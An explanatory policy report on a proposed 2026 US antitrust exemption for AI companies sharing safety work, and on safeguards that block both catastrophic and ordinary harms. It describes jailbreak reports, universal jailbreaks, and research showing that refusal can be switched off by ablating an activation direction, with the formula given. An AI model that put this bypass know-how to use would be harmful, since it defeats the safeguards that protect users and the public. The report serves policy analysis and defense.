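# AI safeguards that prevent both catastrophic and ordinary harm, and how an antitrust exemption limited to catastrophic risk would treat them

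## Antitrust law, AI safety sharing and the exemption proposed in 2026

US antitrust law restricts what competing companies may agree to do and, in some cases, what they may tell one another. The companies that build advanced AI models compete for the same customers, and many of the same people try to misuse their products. A trick that gets one company's chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen can also work on a rival's, and may get either chatbot to write a convincing scam letter. The companies therefore have good reason to share what they learn, but doing so could create some antitrust risk.

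In July 2026 four members of Congress introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105 and H.R. 9914; "the 2026 bill"), which would remove part of the legal risk. It would create an antitrust exemption, a statutory rule that specified conduct among competitors does not violate the antitrust laws. The exemption would apply to six grave security risks ("the covered risks"), such as substantial help with a biological weapon. This report calls any other harm, such as fraud, harassment, self-harm or sexual exploitation, "ordinary harm", however grave it is for the victim. However, much of what AI companies would like to share helps prevent both the covered risks and ordinary harm.

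### What the companies share

A jailbreak report describes an input or method that makes a model give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. It usually includes examples and lists the affected models. The most alarming reports concern universal jailbreaks, which work across many subjects, so a single method may get a model to help with both nerve agents and phishing emails.

A refusal classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those in prohibited categories. Companies can share the classifier, its training examples, or the written definitions of what it should block.

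Misuse detection means finding harmful use of a deployed model by examining accounts, traffic and patterns of requests. A company might share a method, such as a way to spot one person running two hundred accounts, or a signal, such as a particular network address.

In red-teaming, people or programs test a model by trying to make it cause harm. The results record what the testers tried, what the model did and, in the better reports, how much its answer would have helped someone with bad intentions.

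### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court has long read it to cover only unreasonable restraints, since any contract restrains the people who sign it and a literal reading would outlaw most commerce. The section also covers only joint conduct, so it can apply to two companies that agree to hold back their models for safety reasons, but not to a company that decides alone to hold back its own. A court can infer an unsigned agreement from what competitors told each other and then did, which is why in-house lawyers are wary of engineers at rival firms contacting each other.

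Courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn an agreement without weighing evidence of its harms or benefits. This rule covers price-fixing, bid-rigging, dividing up customers or territories, and some group boycotts and agreements to restrict output. Under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effects on competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition, usually in a defined market. The defendant must then justify the agreement by a benefit to competition, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. These cases can take years and be expensive even for the winner.

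Courts normally judge bare exchanges of information under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that even exchanges of price data among competitors are not illegal per se, because they can sometimes make markets work better. A jailbreak report that contains no prices or product plans is quite different from what antitrust enforcers usually pursue, and most such reports would probably survive a lawsuit. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article in Just Security by Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane, concedes that existing law presumably permits some sharing on AI security and argues that the deterrent is uncertainty about enforcement. The concession carries some weight because both men worked on the proposal behind the 2026 bill.

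Agreements to delay a release carry more antitrust risk. A joint delay could look like a restriction of output and therefore, as Just Security notes, a possible per se violation. Safety is also a weak defense under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous engineering. The Court rejected the argument. Under the rule of reason, a defendant can argue that its agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself harms the public.

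The uncertainty is expensive because so many parties can sue. The Justice Department can bring criminal and civil cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a parallel ban on unfair methods of competition. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation can also sue, and a successful plaintiff recovers three times the loss (treble damages) plus legal fees. Each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole sum. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and nearly all states have their own antitrust statutes. A reassuring statement from the federal agencies does not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

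Without an exemption, a company defending an exchange of information has to argue about markets and competitive effects. An exemption lets it win by proving that the exchange fits the description in the statute, whatever the effect on competition. An exemption doesn't oblige anyone to share anything, nor does it make conduct outside its scope illegal. Existing antitrust law still applies to that conduct, which for most exchanges of safety information means the rule of reason.

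### What the 2026 bill protects

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* protects two activities. The first is providing or exchanging information or assistance relating to a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and personnel, so a company could lend a rival a classifier or an engineer as well as send it a report. The second is agreeing to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI to reduce covered risks.

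Companies that want protection for a delay or limit must first send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not have to wait for approval. The bill exempts the notice from public disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. Exchanges of information need no notice. Both activities are open to any "non-Federal entity", a term that includes companies of every size and state and local governments.

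The six covered risks are, in brief:

- theft, distillation, weaponization, training, development or deployment of AI by a covered nation (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) or an entity under its control, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantial help in developing or deploying a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it, with a likely significant impact on security or on national public health or safety;
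- a substantial loss of the ability of those responsible for an AI system to oversee, control or shut it down;
- autonomous improvement of AI that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
- vulnerability to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits a covered nation.

In the item on covered nations, distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which lets a developer copy the existing model's abilities without paying to develop them.

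An exchange must relate to a covered risk, and the companies must also act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with that risk, which the bill defines to allow "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action to be for other purposes. (The June draft applied the same phrase to the use of the information, and the mid-July draft applied it to the information itself.) The bill sets no percentage and gives no examples, so a court would have to decide how much is insubstantial. This definition is the most important part of the bill for a company whose safety staff use the same tools against bioweapons and romance scams.

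A company that receives information or assistance keeps the exemption only if it uses the material for a covered security purpose and has reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. A sender with proper motives can therefore be exempt even if the recipient is not.

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so the company has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. Purpose is a question of fact, and courts often can't settle questions of fact until both sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. A company that qualifies for the exemption could therefore still spend a year or two proving it. It would also want good records of why it shared what it did. If one of its engineers had written that a new filter should also reduce spam, the plaintiff could use that message as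 evidence of a second purpose.

The bill bars courts from reading the exemption for exchanging information as permission for price-fixing, allocating markets, monopolizing or attempting to monopolize, boycotting, or exchanging price or cost information. The bill is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose corresponding clause also includes customer lists and information about future competitive planning. The 2026 bill omits those two, which might matter for misuse detection, where the information worth sharing may well be a customer's identity.

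The forbidden-conduct clause does not mention agreements to delay or limit AI, probably because applying it to them could have cancelled the permission. A joint delay is hard to distinguish from a cut in output, as is a joint refusal to serve some class of users from a boycott. The press release from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), describes the bill as explicitly prohibiting price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts and any other anticompetitive conduct unrelated to legitimate security threats. The bill's text is narrower. It withholds one of its two protections from a stated list of conduct and leaves the rest to existing law, without adding any new prohibitions.

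The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption does not block the injunction if the companies fail to meet their burden of proof, or if the Attorney General shows that their conduct, whatever its purpose, is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. An increase in fraud would not count towards that showing, because fraud is not a covered risk. Private plaintiffs can still sue over anything the exemption does not protect.

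All of this concerns only antitrust liability. A company that gives a rival its users' chat logs could satisfy every condition in the bill and still breach a privacy statute or its own terms of service.

### The harms the bill omits

The bill's list of covered risks does not include fraud, harassment, stalking, encouragement of suicide or self-harm, child sexual abuse material, sexual images of real people made without their consent, defamation, the manufacture of illegal drugs, or violence with guns or ordinary explosives. The bill does not protect a company that shares a safeguard to prevent any of these harms, and if preventing them is more than an insubstantial part of what the company is doing, it may also lose protection for the rest.

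Some financial crimes are borderline cases. A fraud large enough to bring down a hospital network might qualify as a disruption of critical infrastructure. Malware that a criminal gang uses for extortion might be an "offensive cyber weapon", a phrase the bill does not define. In both cases, though, the exemption would apply because of the network attack or the weapon, regardless of any money stolen.

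### Where the bill came from

The exemption proposed in 2026 is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks with competitors because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. In April of that year the agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust law does not prevent legitimate sharing of this kind. Companies remained unsure, and Congress passed the 2015 Act in December 2015. According to Just Security, the 2015 Act may not have changed what antitrust law permitted very much, but it was valuable because it made clear what was permitted.

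The 2026 bill copies the 2015 Act's central wording, that certain sharing "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of" the antitrust laws. It also copies the Act's definition of those laws, which includes state antitrust law so far as it is consistent with federal law. The bill adds a sentence treating the two as consistent unless they conflict, apparently to prevent state-law claims from avoiding the exemption.

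The sponsors present the bill as an extension of this precedent. That is a fair description of how it treats exchanges of information, although the 2015 Act requires only that an exchange have a cybersecurity purpose, not that this be its sole purpose. The bill would also protect agreements to hold back a product, and the 2015 Act contains nothing like that protection.

In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which had given companies some idea of how the agencies would view a joint project. In 2025 Schnabel and Crane developed a legislative proposal on AI security through the Law Reform Institute, where Schnabel is president. The Institute later advised the sponsors' offices on the 2026 bill and supports it.

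Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, brought the idea to Congress on 18 June 2026 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, to which members often try to attach unrelated measures. His amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), protects much the same two activities as the later bill but gives the agencies more power. Companies planning a delay would notify both the Attorney General and the FTC. The exemption would end if either determined that the companies were not acting in good faith or were otherwise "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". By late July, the text no longer included the FTC or let an agency end the exemption by its own determination. Under the 2026 bill, the government has to go to court, and once the companies have proved their defense, it can win an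 injunction only by showing that covered risks would increase.

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed their own version as an amendment to the Senate defense bill on 13 July. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) pages list it as amendment 6561, "ordered to lie on the table". In the Senate, that phrase means the amendment is on file for a senator to call up later, not that the Senate rejected it. Ten days later, Schiff and Banks introduced the stand-alone bill, with Latta and Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, as sponsors in the House.

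Their announcement focuses on Chinese espionage and distillation, and the bill's supporters range from Google to the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Nobody in the announcement mentions scams or child safety. The bill may omit ordinary harm more because it began as a national security measure intended for a defense bill than because its sponsors made a considered judgment about such harm.

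### Where things stood in early December 2026

The 2026 bill went to committee on introduction, and Congress had not enacted it by early December. The fiscal 2027 defense bill remained a more promising route for the exemption because it is very likely to pass in some form. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. It is unclear whether that version contained Latta's amendment. In the Senate, only the Armed Services Committee had passed a version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

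Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that they did not keep it. The exemption could still return in the final text, but that has become politically harder. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in AI development. The Trump administration called that request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The 2026 bill is much narrower, but it would also protect some agreements to slow down.

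The 2015 Act's long-term authority ran out at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed the Act a few months at a time in stopgap funding bills. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the lack of a longer renewal to Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Paul will not allow a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to extend the Act through fiscal 2035, and the House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a similar one in 2025, but none of them has become law.

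Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He also thought that the Act's existing definitions could cover a lot of what companies need for AI, but that it would benefit from an update to deal with distillation.

*Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the renewal in force in early December, which ran out on 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries had asked Congress to use the defense bill to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). On 8 December, House lawmakers released another stopgap bill, which would fund the government through 19 March 2027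 and extend the 2015 Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

The 2026 bill defines "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" by reference to the 2015 Act, so a lapse of that Act would create some uncertainty about what the terms mean. Courts would probably keep applying the old definitions, but a company deciding whether to send a rival a jailbreak report would prefer not to rely on that.

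## What makes a safeguard dual-purpose

A dual-purpose safeguard is a protective measure or piece of information that reduces both covered risks and ordinary harms. One example is a repair that stops a chatbot from both explaining nerve agents and drafting scam letters. A filter that recognizes only questions about growing pathogens is not dual-purpose, because it doesn't reduce ordinary harms.

"Dual-use" describes technology that can help or harm, such as a DNA synthesizer, which can make parts of a vaccine or parts of a virus. It is hard to get the benefit of such technology without the danger. AI companies also apply the term to requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on safety training, has a category of illicit dual-use requests, where roughly the same answer could serve a curious student or a criminal. A dual-purpose safeguard, by contrast, has two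 benefits, and this is a problem only because the 2026 bill protects work on just one of them.

A jailbreak report can be both dual-use and dual-purpose. It is dual-use because defenders can use it to fix a vulnerability and attackers can use it to exploit one. It is also dual-purpose if the vulnerability lets people get help with both weapons and scams. Companies can manage the dual use by choosing recipients carefully, but that doesn't solve the antitrust problem created by the dual purpose.

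### Four places to look for a purpose

Someone who says that a safeguard is "for" preventing bioweapons may be referring to the weakness it fixes, the material being shared, the company's reason for sharing it, or what the recipient does with it. The 2026 bill has separate wording for each.

The list of covered risks includes vulnerability to unauthorized access that could lead to one of the other risks. The U.S. Senate text defines unauthorized access to include unauthorized use, and its examples are copying a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), querying a model to distill it, and tampering with it. Jailbreaking is not among the examples, but it is arguably unauthorized use. If so, a flaw that lets strangers get substantial help with weapons could be a covered risk in its own right, even if most people exploiting it use it to write scam letters.

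Under the bill, the information or assistance need only be "relating to" a covered risk, which is a loose connection. A report on a universal jailbreak relates as much to fraud as to bioweapons.

The act of sharing has to meet the stricter "exclusive purpose" test, which depends on why the company shared. If two companies sent identical files, one because it feared a chemical attack and the other because scammers were driving away its customers, only the first would qualify.

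Finally, the controls the bill requires need only "limit the extent" of a recipient's other uses of the material, which seems to allow some such uses.

An exchange can be catastrophic-only in one of these places and mixed in another. Suppose a company sends a rival a filter that recognizes only questions about pathogens, partly to get the rival's scam detector in return. The weakness and the material concern only a covered risk, but the sharing has a second purpose. Now suppose a company reports a universal jailbreak solely because it fears nerve agents. Its reason for sharing concerns only a covered risk, but the flaw is general, and the recipient may be unable to fix it without also blocking scams. The bill does not specify whether a benefit that was foreseen but was not a reason for sharing counts as a purpose.

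### How a model learns to refuse

How often one safeguard prevents both catastrophic and ordinary harm depends partly on how AI models learn to refuse requests. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text. Its developer then trains it on example conversations, rewarding helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of prohibited ones. The prohibited requests cover weapons, fraud, self-harm and many other subjects, and training on all of them adjusts the same set of weights. This procedure doesn't require the model to learn a separate refusal for each subject, so it could learn one general tendency to refuse or dozens of narrow ones.

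A change to the procedure can therefore affect many subjects at once. The OpenAI paper describes a method that trains a model to give the safest useful answer instead of simply complying or refusing. In tests on four groups of prompts (illicit, erotic, hateful and sensitive), the method was at least as safe as ordinary refusal training, and its safe answers were more helpful. If OpenAI explained the method to a rival, it would be hard to say which of the four groups the explanation was about.

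To find out what a model has learned, researchers look at its activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). They can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and look for a direction in that space that goes with refusal. The usual recipe is to average the activations over harmful prompts, average them over harmless ones, and subtract:

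r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

Researchers then change the model's activations while it is running. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction r to an activation x, giving x + αr. In ablation, they scale r to length one and remove the part of x that lies along it, giving x − (x·r)r. If steering makes the model refuse harmless requests and ablation makes it answer harmful ones, the direction has some causal role in refusal.

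In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that removing a single direction from a model's internal activations largely switched off its refusal of harmful requests. Anyone who can download a model's weights can make the same edit, and free software now automates it. The finding was also the best evidence that refusal is one mechanism. If so, almost any repair to refusal would be dual-purpose.

### A shared core with specialized parts

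Later work suggests that refusal is more complicated than this, with a core shared across subjects and more specialized parts.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of by averaging. They trained a direction to produce refusal when added and compliance when removed, while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found several directions that worked independently of one another, and whole cones (regions spanned by several directions) in which every direction controlled refusal. So refusal is not one-dimensional. But they drew their training prompts from a general collection of harmful requests and did not look for a separate direction for each subject, so a model could still use all of its refusal directions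 for both anthrax and phishing.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, and requests too incomplete to answer. They tested these directions in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The directions were clearly different, but steering along any of them had much the same effect. Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of harmful prompts and 93 to 100 percent of harmless ones. Those figures alone prove little, because a model that refuses everything will look the same whichever direction was used, but the researchers report a similar trade-off at weaker settings. The style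 of the refusal varied more, from moral disapproval to a professional disclaimer.

Their ablation results are more informative about separability. Removing the hate speech direction reversed only 0.4 percent of Gemma's refusals on a mixed set of harmful prompts, 6.5 percent of Qwen's and 19.1 percent of Llama's. Removing one direction computed from all 11 categories together reversed 81.1, 87.1 and 69.5 percent, respectively. Each ablation removes a single dimension, so much of the decision to refuse must depend on a component common to many subjects. Joad and colleagues found the same pattern using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into simpler features. A small set of features recurred across categories, and a long tail of others was specific to particular subjects or styles. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (November 2026) treats category-specific directions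 as established and studies how they alter the manner of refusing.

Other attempts to isolate one subject have partly succeeded. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers tried to sort internal features into seven categories of harm, including fraud, child abuse and physical harm, but some features were shared across categories. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), researchers tried to make a much larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B, refuse only political questions. They could get it to refuse 72 percent of them with a modest rise in refusals elsewhere, but pushing for 100 percent made it refuse most general prompts too.

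The experiment closest to the bill's line between catastrophic and ordinary harm is in *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits a model's weights to strengthen refusal in a chosen category. The researchers then measured refusal in other categories, including a group made up of bioweapons and 18 categories of crime. In both the Llama and the Gemma families, an edit for one category also strengthened refusal in neighboring ones, most strongly in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. A safeguard aimed at an ordinary harm might therefore strengthen refusal of a covered risk as well. But bioweapons were only one of the 19 categories in that group, so the experiment provides little evidence about them in particular.

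Refusing a request is also different from recognizing that it is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compared activations in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some standard formatting. Harmful requests clustered together at the end of the request whether or not the model went on to refuse them, while the clusters at the end of the prompt depended on whether the model refused or complied. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

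The researchers then asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For a harmless request such as baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" to a question is hardly a refusal. The researchers accepted that the refusal direction may do something rather shallow, making the model produce words that sound like refusing.

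Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions may vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. That would explain much about which safeguards serve both purposes. A safeguard that improves a model's recognition of dangerous biology could be fairly specific, whereas one that strengthens the step from recognition to refusal would probably help with every category of risk. Some jailbreaks seem to disrupt that later step, so the model still represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse it.

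Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a bottleneck at about the same place. In four open-weight models, the activations just before the answer begins have only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. At ordinary positions in the text, the three models with a reported comparison have more than 33. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests in one of the models, OLMo-3-7B, refusal depended on a single harm signal and made little use of the broader moral content the model used to judge right and wrong. If one signal serves for every kind of harm, an attacker who can hide it gets past refusal on every subject. But refusal in Llama-3.1-8B drew on broader moral content, and the swapping experiment was small, so most models may not work this way.

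The overlap may extend beyond refusal to how models produce harmful answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that models use the same mechanism for different types of harm, and tests this by deleting weights. Further training on innocuous data tends to weaken a model's safeguards. After such training, an intact Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.300 on a measure of harmfulness, while the version with deleted weights scored 0.036. The benefit was smaller in Qwen2.5-32B, where the score fell from 0.224 to 0.153.

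Overlap can be stronger in one direction than the other. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained simple classifiers on activations to tell refusals from answers. Classifiers trained on safety refusals were 80 to 86 percent accurate on refusals for lack of knowledge, but those trained on refusals for lack of knowledge were only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals. Work on weapons and fraud could be similarly uneven, with one helping the other more than the reverse, but none of these studies tested that.

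The studies also did not sort their prompts by the bill's six covered risks. Most used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, which are small compared with the systems that leading companies would most want to protect, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion or more. Many safeguards also operate outside the model, including lists of suspicious accounts, which work the same way regardless of how the model represents refusal.

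A court applying the exemption would consider why a company acted, which can't be determined from a model's activations. If the model uses the same internal machinery for both harms, the company can foresee that a repair meant for weapons will also reduce scams, but the court couldn't infer from this that the company wanted to reduce them. Expert witnesses could still cite the research. A company might use it to explain that it sent a rival a general repair because a narrow one would have worked badly, and a plaintiff might cite the partial successes to argue that a narrower safeguard was available.

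### A scale of separability

Safeguards differ in how easily a company can pull the two kinds of protection apart. A practical test is to imagine removing everything that guards against ordinary harm, and to ask how much protection against covered risks goes with it. If the answer is none, the safeguard is fully separable. If the company can't remove the ordinary protection without giving up the whole thing, it is inseparable. Most of what companies want to share falls somewhere between, roughly in this order:

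| Safeguard | What happens if the company removes the protection against ordinary harm |
|---|---|
| A filter for biology alone | There is nothing to remove |
| A classifier with a separate score for each category | The company can drop categories, perhaps with some loss of accuracy in the rest |
| A list of suspect accounts | The company can delete accounts involved only in scams, but some accounts may be involved in both |
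| A method for spotting accounts run by the same person | The method has no subject, so the company can only restrict where people use it |
| A repair to a flaw in refusal itself | The repair stops working for covered risks too |

Jailbreak research provides examples of safeguards whose catastrophic and ordinary uses can't be separated. Yu, Do and colleagues reported at a 2025 machine learning conference that different attacks on language models share a mechanism, which amounts to ablating the refusal direction. A defense against that mechanism has no separate biology portion that a lawyer could extract and share on its own. Neither does *HARC* (2026), a training method that ties a model's harmfulness and refusal directions more closely together to make them harder for an attacker to suppress.

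The scale applies to the harms a safeguard prevents, which may differ from the harms described in the material used to build it. A company can easily delete the scam examples from a jailbreak report and leave the weapons examples. The report would then appear to concern only catastrophic risk, but the fix it made possible would still block scams.

A safeguard's place on the scale also depends on engineering choices. A company facing a universal jailbreak could leave the flaw alone and put a biology filter in front of the model. That filter is separable and might be quick to build, but the jailbreak would still work for offensive cyber weapons, another covered risk, until the company built a filter for those too. Pressure to keep safeguards separable could therefore make them worse at preventing the harms the bill covers.

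### An example exchange between two labs

The following exchange is invented, but each part resembles something that AI companies share or might want to share.

Lab A and Lab B sell competing chatbots. Lab A's fraud team is testing whether its model will help write fake invoices when one tester finds a universal jailbreak. Out of curiosity, the tester tries it on other subjects, and the model gives substantial help with a biological weapon. A short test on Lab B's public chatbot shows that the jailbreak works there too. Lab A sends Lab B four things:

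- a report describing the jailbreak, with examples of both fraud and weapons requests;
- a refusal classifier that gives a separate score for each of 12 categories. Two concern covered risks (biological and chemical weapons, and offensive cyber weapons). The other ten are fraud, harassment, stalking, self-harm, child sexual abuse material, sexual images made without consent, defamation, illegal drugs, guns and ordinary explosives;
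- a list of 60 accounts that Lab A suspects of having used the jailbreak. As far as it can tell, 56 used it only for scams, and four used it for scams and also asked about pathogens;
- the findings of its red team from 200 test conversations, of which 180 concerned fraud and 20 concerned weapons.

The package contains no prices, costs or product plans. Lab A's head of safety approved it because of the weapons answers, and would not have contacted a competitor about fake invoices alone. She told Lab B this in her message, and added that the fix "should help with scams as well".

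Lab B retrains its model to resist the jailbreak, so the model helps less with both weapons and fraud. It switches on all 12 categories of the classifier, since the other ten are already there and work well. It checks the 60 accounts against its own records and closes the nine it finds, eight for scams and one for both scams and questions about pathogens. Its engineers read the red-team findings and add the weapons and fraud tests to the set they run before each release.

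## Shared jailbreak reports

In the example exchange, Lab A's jailbreak report contains a method and some examples of what it unlocks. A fuller report would have the parts below, and a competitor could use some of them to learn about the sender's business as well as the flaw.

| Part of the report | Use to the recipient | What it could reveal about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Affected models and versions | Checking its own models for the same weakness | Names or test dates of unreleased models |
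| Severity | Deciding how fast to act | What the sender's model can do with its safeguards down |
| Harm categories tested | Learning how far the flaw reaches | Which kinds of abuse the sender sees most |
| Reproduction details (requests, answers, success rates) | Confirming the flaw and testing the repair | Customers' conversations, if the flaw turned up in live use |
| Fix | Copying or adapting it | How the sender's safeguards work and how many harmless requests they block |
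| Timetable for repair and publication | Finishing its own repair before attackers learn of the flaw | Release plans |

Release plans are probably the most sensitive item under antitrust law, because rivals who know each other's plans can avoid competing directly. They are also easy to leave out, since a recipient can act on "affects our current public models" without learning what comes next. Details of the fix are harder to omit, because anyone copying a filter wants to know how many harmless requests it blocks. Customers care about that figure too, so labs compete on it. A lab that shares it mostly hurts itself. The antitrust risk would come from two labs using such figures to agree on how strict both products should be.

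### Warnings between rivals

In April 2024, after briefing researchers at competing labs in confidence, Anthropic published *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a paper on an attack that worked on its own models and on other companies'. The main chart in the announcement showed harmful answers about violence and hatred, deception, discrimination, and regulated goods such as drugs, none of which is a covered risk. Two months later Microsoft published a jailbreak it called Skeleton Key, after warning the other developers whose models were vulnerable.

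The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since made such warnings more formal. In March 2025, all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information with one another. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists these as vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats such as suspected attackers, and "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm. It describes the sharing as narrowly limited to key risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

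That scope may still be wider than the 2026 bill's. The agreement's description of a vulnerability covers anything that may compromise a model's "safety, security, or intended functionality", whatever harm results. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of what members receive, including improving defenses against known attack methods "for safety and security purposes only". Making a chatbot less able to write scam letters is a safety purpose on any ordinary reading. A member could therefore probably use a Forum report to reduce fraud without breaching the agreement, but the bill would require the member to have controls limiting that use.

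Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks by February 2026, and the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside it, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that few details of the sharing mechanism are public. The later updates give no counts either, so outsiders can't tell how many of the shared jailbreaks concern ordinary harm.

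The agreement shows that six companies with good antitrust lawyers think they can share some jailbreaks without an exemption. But Just Security points out that SpaceXAI and the startups don't belong to the Forum. For jailbreak reports, an exemption might therefore matter most to companies outside the Forum and to engineers who want to send a warning the same day.

Companies can also take a report about a rival's model to the government. In June 2026 Amazon told US officials about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested the model at the White House's request. On 12 June the government put export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The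 2026 bill would have made little difference to Amazon's decision, because it covers exchanges between non-Federal entities and courts generally don't treat an appeal to the government as an antitrust violation.

The episode did produce a draft severity scale, which Anthropic worked on with partners including Amazon and published soon after the models returned. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many distinct offensive tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it.

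The scale covers only cyberattacks, and Anthropic treats fraud and scams without malware as outside the scope of its cyber safeguards. A jailbreak that also gets a model to write scam letters therefore scores no higher for breadth. In November the Forum proposed its own rating system, modeled on the one security teams use for ordinary software flaws. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

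Outside researchers find many jailbreaks but often can't warn other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies' programs for weapons-related jailbreaks require a nondisclosure agreement, and it is unclear whether a participant may tell a rival lab that its model has the same flaw. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 requires no such agreement and expressly lets researchers report to other affected companies.

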